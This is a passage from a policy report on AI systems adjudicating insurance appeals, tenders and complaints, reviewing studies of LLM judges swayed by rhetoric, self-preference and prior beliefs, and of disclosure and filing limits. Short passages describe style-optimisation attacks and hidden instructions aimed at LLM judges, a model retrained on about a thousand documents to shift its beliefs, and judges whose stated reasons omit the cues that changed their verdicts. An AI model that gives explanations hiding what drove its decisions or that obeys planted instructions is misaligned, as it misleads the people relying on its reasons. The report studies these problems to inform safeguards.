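Hwang and colleagues report that scores rose by "up to 8% on average". In their detailed results for four of the judges, 8% is the increase for a single combination, in which GPT-3.5-turbo read consistency appeals on one test set and the average score rose from 3.88 to 4.19. The average increase for each of the seven techniques was between 0.9% and 3.6%, and these averages include only the combinations in which the score rose. GPT-4o's scores fell in 28 of 42 combinations, and telling it that most people agreed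 lowered its scores on all six test sets.

The judges also scored flawed solutions generously when these contained no persuasive language. GPT-3.5-turbo gave them around 4 out of 5. Some credit for a sound method may be fair, but marking this lenient is a bigger problem than the effect of flattery.

Larger models were not much less susceptible to rhetoric. It raised scores more often with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion version, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini. Two appeals together had more effect than one, raising the scores given by Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized Chinese model, by up to 10.6%. Hwang and colleagues also had this model compare pairs of solutions. Adding a consistency appeal to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%, and almost all of the gain came from comparisons that had previously been ties.

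They then told Qwen to ignore attempts at persuasion. The instruction weakened some appeals, including those to consistency and pity, but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to make things worse, because the persuasive language ended up in the reasoning. They tried these remedies on only one model and one test set, so a newer model might do better.

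An instruction to ignore rhetoric would be hard to apply in an insurance appeal or a benefit claim. A specialist's endorsement is an appeal to authority, but it is also medical evidence, so an adjudicator has to find out whether the specialist exists and what she wrote. Similarly, hardship may be a legal ground for relief as well as an appeal to sympathy.

Some evidence suggests that rhetoric also sways AI systems outside mathematics. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026), in *LLM-based adversarial persuasion attacks on fact-checking systems*, used an LLM to reword claims with 15 persuasion techniques. Automated fact-checkers became substantially worse at both verifying the claims and finding evidence about them. An adjudicator that searches a patient's file might also become worse at finding evidence if the wording of the appeal determines what it searches for.

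An AI adjudicator's written reasons may not mention the irrelevant factors that influenced its decision. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), LLM judges changed their verdicts in response to superficial cues about a text's source or date, often without mentioning the cue in their explanations. The changes were larger for creative writing than for factual answers, and cues about ethnicity had almost no effect.

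Deliberate attacks can sway an AI adjudicator more than ordinary rhetoric can. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, software that optimised a text's style against an LLM judge raised scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale while keeping the meaning. A submission can also contain hidden instructions to the AI that reads it, which is a security risk even if the adjudicator weighs arguments well.

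### Preference for AI-written text

Self-preference is an LLM's tendency to rate its own text above equivalent text from others. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied it with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before LLMs were widely used. Each LLM wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. It then compared its summary with the human's, without the rest of the résumé, and chose which was stronger.

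After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own summaries over human-written ones. The bias is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human's, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it would pick its own about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%. Xu and colleagues also compared three LLMs with human raters, and these LLMs still picked their own summaries when the raters preferred the human's.

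Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, an LLM filled four interview slots from ten résumés. Five candidates each had two versions, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by that same LLM. The versions with the LLM's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. If the 60% is a relative increase, it means a 49% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 31% for the human-written version.

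They tried two remedies: an instruction to disregard whether a human or an AI had written the text, and a panel in which the evaluator and two much smaller models voted.

| Evaluator | Bias at first | With the instruction | With the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The panel's results are less impressive than they look, because random voting could account for much of the improvement. If the two extra members tossed coins, they would split half the time, leaving the decision to the evaluator, and otherwise agree and decide the outcome at random. That would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o, but it would also make the panel worse at spotting good candidates.

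The LLMs may have favored polished AI prose in general, not their own in particular. When Xu and colleagues had them compare two AI-written summaries, the preferences were weaker and mixed. DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 12% to 16% towards its own summaries, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. Either kind of preference would disadvantage a filer who writes without AI, but if everyone uses AI, a model's preference for its own prose would still favor filers who used the same model as the adjudicator.

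The evidence for self-preference in the narrow sense is disputed. An LLM that picks its own bad answer may be unable to tell which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating four earlier studies, not including Xu's. It replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked how often the judge still voted for it. On average, votes for the replacement accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

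Tests on newer models give mixed evidence of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to judge lists of story elements. LLMs had picked the elements from a fixed pool, so the lists didn't show their authors' writing styles. No general self-preference remained after Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that barely distinguished between lists and adjusted for each list's quality and each judge's strictness. But labels alone changed the scores. Whichever model had made a list, it scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as the judge's own than when it was credited to another model.

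This design removes style, the most plausible reason an adjudicator would favour its own kind of appeal letter. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested medical answers with their style intact, and every LLM judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so removing names from submissions would probably not help much.

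### What this means for ranked bids

A tender resembles recruitment because candidates compete for a few places. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which every applicant uses AI. Eleven LLMs wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10.

When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by the most favoured writer scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by the least favoured scored 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Some self-preference remained. It was highest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none.

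Pagan and colleagues then used CVs to split the candidates for each job into a stronger and a weaker half, and gave each half a different writer. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used a small free model and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference in writers. Even when everyone used the same writer, ordinary variation in the scores displaced about two.

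In a tender, the price, certificates and record of past work serve the same purpose as the CV. Many tenders score the written "quality" sections separately. If an AI adjudicator does this, the writer will probably matter more than if the adjudicator sees everything together. But this does not hold for every model. DeepSeek V3.2's rankings of the writers became more lopsided once it saw the CVs.

A bias of a tenth of a point would decide only close contests. The much larger bias Xu reported would apply if some bidders still wrote their own proposals. Small firms without AI tools would then be at a disadvantage against competitors whose offers were no better.

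The evaluators in Pagan's study gave the most credit to letters that stayed close in meaning to the job advertisement. A good bid should answer the buyer's specification, so part of this preference is legitimate. But an LLM can write a bid that echoes the specification even when the firm cannot meet it.

### Agreement with the conclusion

LLMs also rate an argument more highly when they agree with its conclusion. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were, using a set of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. The statement that drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19 scored 6 out of 7, and the same sentence without "not" scored 1. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither offers any evidence. For misinformation, the most biased model's scores for a claim and its negation differed by an average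 of 3.4 points.

Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the bias for harmful claims and misinformation. When models scored bare assertions highly, 88% of their explanations mentioned that evidence was missing.

The models' scores may be defensible, since an adjudicator should be hard to convince that bleach cures anything, and a true statement is arguably more convincing than a false one. To test whether training alone could shift the scores, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a small open model, OLMo-3 7B, on about a thousand documents that praised him. In the most extreme cases, its score for the bare statement that he is smart rose from 1 to 6, and its score for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. The average shifts were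 closer to one point. Because there were no facts about Anvik, the training must have caused the change.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to adjudication, seven models had to judge a claim from a document that supported it. The models often overrode the document when the claim contradicted what they had learned in training. For misinformation, the measured override rate ranged from 19% for OLMo-3 7B to 90% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Distrusting the document was often sensible, since the claims were false. But an adjudicator would face the same conflict if a patient submitted a specialist's letter that contradicted the usual medical advice, and the letter might be right.

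Prior belief is most dangerous to people with justified but unusual claims. Suppose one in ten appeals for a rare treatment is justified, and a patient has a test result that is 20 times as likely in a justified case as in an unjustified one. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the test result raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%, so the appeal should probably succeed. An adjudicator that also gives less weight to the test result because it points to an unlikely conclusion counts the 1-to-9 odds twice. It gets odds of 20 to 81, a probability of about 20%, and refuses the appeal.

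Content appeals have the same problem. A user who reposts a conspiracy theory to mock it needs the adjudicator to accept an unlikely reading of a post that looks like many harmful ones.

A paired test will not find bias from the adjudicator's prior beliefs, because both versions of the case argue for the same conclusion. This bias is a reaction to the conclusion, which is part of the case's substance, and not to how the case is presented. Finding it requires a set of unusual claims that are known to be justified.

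### Ranking the effects

The ranking below starts with the effects that have the strongest evidence from tasks resembling real decisions. Order effects in legal cases would also rank near the top.

| Effect | Strength of the evidence | Closeness to real adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wording and style in general | Strong: Shin and colleagues on human decisions, Priest on AI ones | High: real complaints and realistic remedies |
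| 2. Preference for AI-written over human-written text | Strong for the models that Xu and colleagues tested, which are now old | Medium: real résumés, but judged on the summary alone |
| 3. Agreement with the conclusion | Fairly strong: 15 models and several tasks, but many of the models are small | Low to medium: mostly ratings of general claims |
| 4. Rhetorical appeals | Moderate: small and uneven effects in older models | Low: mostly mathematics |
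| 5. Preference for one's own text over other AI text | Disputed | Medium: job applications and medical answers |

Ranking these influences by likely harm would change their order. Filers can buy better writing or get it free, and the complaints study suggests that LLMs help people who would otherwise do badly. But someone with a rare disease cannot change the conclusion their appeal has to argue for. Whether the adjudicator agrees with the conclusion ranks only third on this list, yet it may well cause the worst wrongful denials.

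None of the studies measured how often these effects lead to wrong decisions in real appeals, because that requires cases with a reliable right answer. Insurers have records of refusals that external reviewers later overturned, and they could help by checking how their AI adjudicators decide those cases.

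## Disclosure of AI use, evidence and decision criteria

Courts, public buyers and scientific conferences have often responded to AI-written text by demanding disclosure. Disclosure covers four duties, two for filers and two for the bodies that decide.

| Duty | Who owes it | In an appeal over a refused scan |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship label | Filer | The letter states that an AI system wrote it |
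| Disclosure of evidence | Filer | The letter mentions last month's scan, which found nothing, and gives a source for each medical claim |
| Notice of AI use | Decision-maker | The insurer tells the patient that an AI system will read the appeal |
| Disclosure of criteria and reasons | Decision-maker | The insurer publishes its six-week physiotherapy rule and explains any refusal by reference to it |

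People sometimes defend one of these duties with reasons that support another. For example, a judge might want authorship labels because LLMs invent court cases, but a rule about sources would address that problem more directly.

An authorship label helps an adjudicator only if three doubtful assumptions hold: filers comply, authorship has some connection to the merits, and adjudicators treat labelled submissions fairly.

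### Compliance with labelling rules

In December 2023, Canada's Federal Court told parties to declare AI-generated content in their filings. Its updated notice (Federal Court, 2024) asks for a declaration in the first paragraph, covering either the whole document or particular paragraphs. According to Chief Justice Paul Crampton in National Magazine's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*, "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 contained one. Even if AI had helped with only one filing in ten, about one in 700 of those filings would have complied.

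Some filers probably didn't know about the rule or didn't realise that it applied to them. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video in which Justice Alan Diner explained that lawyers must declare asking an AI for the leading cases, even if they check that every case exists, but need not declare using a grammar checker. Ignorance became a weaker excuse over time. In October 2025, Crampton said that more than half the people at legal conferences raised their hands when asked whether they used AI, yet very few lawyers had made declarations (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*).

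By then the court had penalised one immigration lawyer, who had to pay $100. It discovered his undeclared use of AI because his brief cited two cases that didn't exist. If the citations had been genuine, the court would probably never have known. Courts that enforce a labelling rule this way catch careless filers but miss AI-written briefs that are persuasive and accurate.

More people disclose AI use when they are required to. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a section on AI use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 of these sections and found that 159 reported AI help, from polishing sentences to running experiments. Some were too vague to show what the AI had done. For example, "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting commas or drafting the argument.

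Writers also see less need for disclosure than readers do. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found this gap in a study of hypothetical writing situations. When writers used AI with little deliberate intention, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less necessary. This complicates a rule that relies on writers to judge what to declare.

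### What a label reveals about the merits

The hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 appeals a week, of which 400 are justified. If AI wrote 70% of the justified appeals and 70% of the unjustified ones, 700 appeals would be labeled as AI-written, and 280 of those, or 40%, would be justified, the same share as among all appeals.

If AI wrote 60% of the justified appeals and 80% of the unjustified ones, the label would be some evidence against an appeal. Of the 720 labelled appeals, 240 would be justified, so a labelled appeal would have a 33% chance of being justified, compared with 40% for all appeals.

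These figures apply only if everyone discloses AI use honestly. If half the people with unjustified AI-written appeals left off the label, its presence would support the opposite conclusion.

| AI's share of justified and unjustified appeals | Labelled and justified | Labelled and unjustified | Chance that a labelled appeal is justified | Chance that an unlabelled appeal is justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
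| 70% and 70%, all declared | 280 | 420 | 40% | 40% |
| 60% and 80%, all declared | 240 | 480 | 33% | 57% |
| 60% and 80%, half the unjustified AI-written appeals undeclared | 240 | 240 | 50% | 31% |

In the last case, an insurer that marked down labelled appeals would penalise the group with the better claims. It would also teach filers to leave off the label.

Even if everyone discloses AI use honestly, the label is weak evidence. It multiplies the odds that an appeal is justified by 0.75 (60% divided by 80%), whereas the test result in the earlier rare-treatment example multiplied them by 20. An adjudicator who has already checked the physiotherapy record probably learns nothing more from the label. Nobody knows the real shares of justified and unjustified insurance appeals that use AI, but as AI use becomes universal, which seems nearly true at ICLR, both shares approach 100% and the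 label stops distinguishing between appeals.

Authorship matters where the wording is itself the evidence. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The declaration is meant to ensure that the evidence is in their own words. Expert witnesses could still use AI in this way, but would have to declare and explain it. Lawyers already take professional responsibility for their arguments, and the Council recommended no general declaration for these, as Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports.

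The Civil Justice Council's earlier consultation paper, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), also gave a practical reason. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it, and disputes over the declaration could add to delays.

An insurance appeal usually contains both argument and evidence. The argument that the plan covers a scan is advocacy, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. The patient's description of her pain is closer to testimony, and an LLM that turns "it hurts at night" into "severe nocturnal pain" has changed the evidence. Asking whether an LLM reworded that description would be more useful than labeling the whole letter as AI-assisted.

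### How readers treat labelled text

Suppose a patient speaks little English and has a tremor that makes typing slow. She dictates the facts in Portuguese, and an LLM writes an accurate letter in English. Her appeal is justified. Another patient could avoid a penalty for AI use by writing his own letter, but she can't.

Her label might well hurt her with human readers. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) reports 990 evaluations from 261 people across six kinds of communication. Disclosure generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The drops were largest in social and personal writing, and readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

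*LLM or Human?* (2026) found the reverse for summaries of research. Participants trusted an abstract more when they learned that an LLM had assisted with it, and were often suspicious of abstracts without a disclosure, even those written entirely by people. They sometimes inferred AI use from fluency, word choice or irregular structure, all of which can also reflect a writer's first language. So the Portuguese speaker might face suspicion even if she wrote the letter on her own.

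The best evidence on how AI readers respond to disclosure comes from scientific papers. Leysen and colleagues took 150 real ICLR submissions and changed only the statement of AI use. Six AI reviewers (five LLMs and the decision model Jev) produced 23,652 reviews of the different versions. Statements disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. When the statement said that AI had done all the work, every reviewer's average rating fell. A statement that AI had planned and run the experiments, with authors checking each step, significantly lowered the ratings given by Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

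These results are fairly encouraging for the patient, provided that the label describes what the AI did. "AI translated and wrote up my account" resembles the statements that the reviewers tolerated, while "AI wrote this letter" resembles the ones they penalised. But Leysen and colleagues tested only one wording for each level of AI use, and they tested it on scientific papers rather than appeals. The reviewers may also have had a sensible reason to mark down papers that AI produced alone, because a research paper depends on how somebody did the work, whereas a patient's entitlement to a scan doesn't depend on who typed the request.

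Even a small penalty for disclosing AI use can change which papers are accepted when they are ranked. In a simulation, Leysen and colleagues let one AI reviewer accept the best 27.4% of papers, then had one accepted paper at a time disclose that it had used an AI agent. Where the penalty was statistically significant, disclosure raised the share of accepted papers that were rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points above the share that a second review alone would have rejected. With a much finer score calculated from Jev's probabilities, the increase was 77 points. A finer scale produces fewer ties than a scale with six ratings, so even a slight penalty can push a paper below its neighbours. A bidder that disclosed its AI use in a closely scored tender could lose in the same way if its rivals did not disclose theirs.

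The UK government tries to prevent this in *PPN 017* (2025), its guidance for central government buyers. Buyers may use its sample questions to ask bidders whether they used AI to write a tender and whether they checked the result for accuracy. They should not score the answers or take them into account when assessing the tender, and they must not discriminate against suppliers over them. The guidance also suggests more due diligence when bidders use AI, such as site visits, presentations and clarification questions. A firm that discloses AI use may therefore face checks that a firm falsely denying it avoids. Buyers could remove this incentive to lie by applying the same checks to every leading bid. There seems to be no public data on how bidders answer.

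Canada's Federal Court made a similar promise in May 2024 that a declaration alone would not count against filers. A human judge can try to keep such a promise, but instructing an LLM to ignore a declaration is less dependable, since the earlier experiments found that LLM judges often react to labels without mentioning them in their reasons. If an agency wants labels for statistics, it can ask the question in a separate field and remove the answer before the AI adjudicator reads the case. This protects the Portuguese speaker without requiring her to reveal a disability to claim an exemption.

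### Certifying content instead of authorship

Several courts now require filers to vouch for the contents of their documents. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that, from the start of 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves in the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Judges may strike out a document, treat the affected argument as abandoned, dismiss an appeal or impose costs. *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026) describes a similar duty to certify that citations exist and are accurate. Connecticut's rule also covers evidence produced by AI tools, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

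Other American courts combine the two approaches. The Civil Justice Council quotes an order by a Pennsylvania magistrate judge that requires filers to name the AI tool, mark the passages it generated and certify every citation. Authorship labels are also still spreading. In October 2026, a county court in Georgia began requiring a disclaimer on motions written with AI, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026).

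Certification is the better rule for invented sources, because an opponent or a clerk can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. A false citation does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it. The problem may be shrinking. Henderson writes that Damien Charlotin, who tracks court cases involving AI-invented citations, found fewer in 2026 and credits greater awareness and better LLMs. But certification does little about persuasion, because a brief can quote ten real cases accurately and still omit one that went the other way.

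The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates access to public records, does not rely on labels or certificates. Anyone can ask a British public authority for information it holds, and authorities complained that AI-written requests were long, vague and full of legal errors. ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) explains that the guidance, published in May 2026, did not change the law. According to ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, a request is not invalid because it was written with AI or contains a wrong legal reference. Staff can correct the error or ask what the person wants. They may refuse a request that is too burdensome or repetitive, whether or not AI wrote it.

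The ICO also offers authorities a website notice that asks people using AI to check that their request is short, accurate and limited to what they want. Doing so can help requesters avoid delays, because an authority's 20 working days to respond start again if it has to ask for clarification (mySociety, *New ICO guidance*, 2026).

This approach suits information requests because a person's motives and eloquence hardly affect whether they are entitled to the information. It is not enough for an insurance appeal, because the insurer has to judge whether the medical claims are true.

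### When silence counts against a filer

Economists have studied when a decision-maker should hold a party's silence against it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who can withhold information about a product but can't lie. If the seller withholds something, a sensible buyer will suspect that it is bad.

In a simple example, four equally common kinds of patient have medical records that would show an 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% chance that a scan is justified. If nobody sends records, the insurer assumes the average, 50%, for everyone. The patients at 80% and 60% can do better by sending theirs. The average for the remaining patients then falls to 30%, so the patients at 40% send theirs too. Only the patients at 20% are left, and the insurer can correctly treat missing records as a sign of a weak case.

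Milgrom and John Roberts extended this reasoning in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They showed that a decision-maker can reach the same decision as one with full information by assuming the worst about anything a party leaves out. With a single party, this works only if the decision-maker knows what the party wants and what it could have revealed, and the party's claims are verifiable.

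The theory doesn't support authorship labels, because nobody can reliably verify that a person wrote a letter without AI. A filer can therefore falsely deny using AI at little risk. A missing label might mean that the filer wrote the letter without AI, didn't know the rule or broke it.

Medical evidence fits the theory better, but some patients can't get their records. Suppose there are 400 patients, 100 at each level, and a quarter at each level have no records. Then 25 patients at each of the 80%, 60% and 40% levels stay silent, along with all 100 patients at 20%, whether or not they have records. The average case among silent patients is about 37%. If the insurer treats them all as average, it is too generous to a patient hiding a weak record and far too harsh on a patient with an 80% case whose clinic never sent the file. If it assumed the worst about everyone who stays silent, it would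 treat the latter as a 20% case.

A patient may also not know which facts matter, or may not notice that her AI drafting tool left out the earlier scan. The theory also works only if the reader is sceptical. Many of the LLM judges that Suttle and Lillis tested abandoned their own view after a single one-sided argument, which suggests they wouldn't reliably check for what the argument had left out. A decision-maker with a financial stake may be tempted to be too sceptical. An insurer, for example, could treat every gap in a file as damning because refusing a claim is cheaper than paying it.

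A general duty of candour, like the one that binds American lawyers in one-sided hearings, would be hard for patients to follow. It is easier to answer a specific question, such as "Have you had a scan of this area in the past year, and what did it show?" The question tells the patient that the fact matters, and it lets the insurer distinguish "no" from "I don't know" or a blank. If the patient can't get the record, the insurer should help her find it before drawing conclusions from its absence. Asking the question makes an accidental omission much less likely, but checking the answer against the record is a separate safeguard.

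### Telling filers that an AI will read their submissions

Some decision-makers now have to disclose their own AI use. Nebraska requires health insurers to tell patients and providers when they use AI to review care, and to explain it on their websites, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Other states also let regulators inspect the tools.

Courts have made voluntary commitments about their own use of AI. The Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rules out using AI in judgments unless the court first consults the public, but acknowledges that AI now assists the court's translators. In England, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has published a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

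A patient appealing an insurer's decision needs to know whether AI sorts appeals, recommends outcomes or decides them, and how to point out something it missed. A notice that the insurer "uses AI" isn't much help, because the AI might be doing anything from reading scanned forms to refusing her appeal. A drawback of disclosure is that filers can tailor their letters to an LLM. But companies that write appeals for a living will assume an LLM is used anyway, so withholding this information mostly disadvantages people who write their own.

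### Publishing the decision criteria

The strongest reason to publish criteria is that people with justified claims can then prove them. Suppose that 60 of the insurer's 400 justified appeals each week fail because patients who completed six weeks of physiotherapy didn't know they had to show it. Publishing the rule and asking for the clinic's record should prevent most of those denials.

Publishing the criteria also helps people who tailor their appeals to fit them. If the adjudicator accepts the bare sentence "I completed six weeks of physiotherapy", an AI writing tool can add it to every letter. If the sentence succeeds in only one in ten of the 600 unjustified appeals, the insurer makes 60 wrongful grants, as many errors as it avoided. This happens because the adjudicator accepts the sentence without the record. Tailoring does little harm when a criterion is hard for an unjustified appeal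 to meet.

The same applies to tenders. A bidder can answer "Describe your commitment to safety" by repeating the specification, but has much less room to improve its score through wording when the request is "List your reportable accidents over the past three years."

This suggests that agencies should publish the rules and the evidence that satisfies them. It is less clear whether they should also publish an AI adjudicator's exact instructions, scoring weights and cut-offs. If the adjudicator responds to some phrase that has nothing to do with the merits, publishing these details could help filers find the phrase, but it could also help researchers and patients' groups find it first.

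Keeping decision criteria secret offers less protection than it seems to, and it favours the filers best equipped to exploit them. A company that writes appeals can send some letters with a phrase and some without, then compare the results. If the phrase raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, about 400 letters of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could gather those results in a few weeks, while a patient who files one appeal learns almost nothing about the criteria.

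British public authorities can't count on secrecy. According to the ICO, freedom of information law covers the prompts and outputs they keep when their staff use AI for work, although an exemption may apply. Private insurers have no duty to disclose this material under that law.

The reasons for a refusal matter as much as the published rule. A patient who is told only that her treatment is "not medically necessary" has to guess what was missing, and her next letter will probably be longer and more emotional. If she is told "The plan requires six weeks of physiotherapy, and your file shows four," she can send the missing record or explain why the rule shouldn't apply. That answer also helps a dishonest filer, but he would still need a clinic's record of two more weeks of treatment.

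## Limits on the length and number of submissions

Disclosure rules do little to reduce the amount of text that arrives. TechRadar's November 2026 article *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that complaints to UK public bodies have grown sharply in number and length, and that many public servants blame AI chatbots. The council in Dorset, on England's south coast, received 2,400 complaints in 2025/26, up from fewer than 800 five years earlier, according to the local radio station Keep 106. One officer now spends all day entering them into the council's system.

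A body that uses AI to decide AI-written claims can cap the words or pages in a submission and the number of submissions one person can make. It can also charge a fee for each filing and check the filer's identity. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, advice from the law firm CMS, suggests that organisations consider "reasonable word limits" and set boundaries on how often complainants write.

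| Limit | One complaint of 200 pages | One person filing 10,000 short complaints | 10,000 people filing one short complaint each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length cap | Shortens it | No effect | No effect |
| Filing cap | No effect | Stops it, if the person can't use false names | No effect |
| Fee per filing | Little effect | Makes it expensive | Deters some people, including some with justified complaints |
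| Identity check | No effect | Exposes false names, so that a filing cap works | Little effect, apart from the extra step |

A cap on filings per person depends on an identity check because an LLM can write under 10,000 names as easily as under one. Under ICO guidance, British public authorities should already check whether a request is legally valid if they suspect that the requester is using a pseudonym or that a bot is sending requests with no human involved. Simple tests for bots are becoming less useful because programs can now pass the picture puzzles that websites use to block them.

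Filing caps can also block people with legitimate claims. Someone with a chronic illness may receive four refusals in a month and have good grounds to appeal against all of them. An insurer could avoid this by allowing one appeal per refusal instead of a fixed number per person. Information requests and complaints don't always respond to a particular decision, so limits on them have to apply per person or only to people who abuse the process. EU law takes the second approach by requiring platforms to suspend users who repeatedly file baseless complaints.

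### The evidence for agentic flooding

The choice of limit depends on whether AI is producing more submissions or longer ones. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for both in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, calling a rise in the number of requests "quantitative flooding" and a rise in their complexity "qualitative flooding".

The search covered 12 countries and included services such as benefits, courts and tax, as well as public consultations and information requests. An LLM with web search listed 2,288 services that might be affected. A case entered the dataset only if there was a plausible way for AI to make filing easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from officials or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. A human reviewer made the final decision on each case.

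Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them (69%). In the other 26, only outside sources did. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%), with both changes in 42. In 87% of the cases, people used LLMs to write text with little effort and handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own.

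Certain German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. In Brazil, some people tried to get disability benefits with medical certificates forged by AI. Limits on length or number would not catch this kind of fraud, because a forged document can be a single page.

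Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset can't show that AI caused any of these surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and in some the rise began before ChatGPT's release. The 69% figure also doesn't measure how often officials in general blame AI, because the dataset includes only surges that someone blamed on AI. The 90% figure may overstate the role of length, because a clerk can recognise a rambling 60-page letter as machine-written, but a short online form filled in by AI looks like any other.

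Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the officials aren't fully independent. They read similar news about AI, and blaming AI may be easier than admitting that an office has too few staff. The dataset is good evidence that many public bodies receive long AI-written submissions and struggle with them, but it doesn't show how much of their backlog would remain without AI.

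Governments had responded in 56% of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, for example to analyse public comments or detect forged medical certificates, and made small changes to the service in 13. In 14 cases they made filing harder, which Schmitz and colleagues call adding friction. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether these responses worked. They expect friction to work because it has contained earlier surges, and they worry that governments will choose it because it is quick.

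### The decision to file

A simple model from economics shows why cheaper writing brings in more cases, and weaker ones. A person files when the chance of success multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost of filing:

p × B > c, or equivalently p > c / B

Suppose that winning is worth £500. If filing costs £50, it is worthwhile only for people with more than a 10% chance of success. If an LLM cuts the cost to £1, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Someone with a 1% chance would lose £45 on average by filing at the old cost but gain £4 at the new one.

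Besides spending money, filers have to learn the rules, write the letter, find the documents and put up with the stress. In *Drowning in slop*, Freedman (2026), a writer on British public policy, argues that governments often deliberately make procedures hard to use to ration demand, and that AI removes this restraint.

The difficulty of filing was a poor way to limit claims, because it tested how well people cope with paperwork. Someone who would pay £300 to avoid writing a formal letter files a £500 claim only if her chance of winning exceeds 60%. A confident writer who would pay only £50 to avoid it files even with an 11% chance. AI brings both thresholds close to zero, so the additional filings will include strong cases that the old procedure kept out as well as hopeless ones. Local Government Lawyer makes a similar point about people who used to struggle with formal correspondence, and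 adds that public bodies still have a legal duty to consider what they send.

AI can also change how likely people think they are to succeed. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports on research for the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. The research found that AI was more likely to steer unhappy clients away from complaining than towards it. This filters out weak complaints without a fee if the advice is accurate, but it filters out good ones if the advice is too pessimistic, as it might be from a tool trained on an insurer's past refusals.

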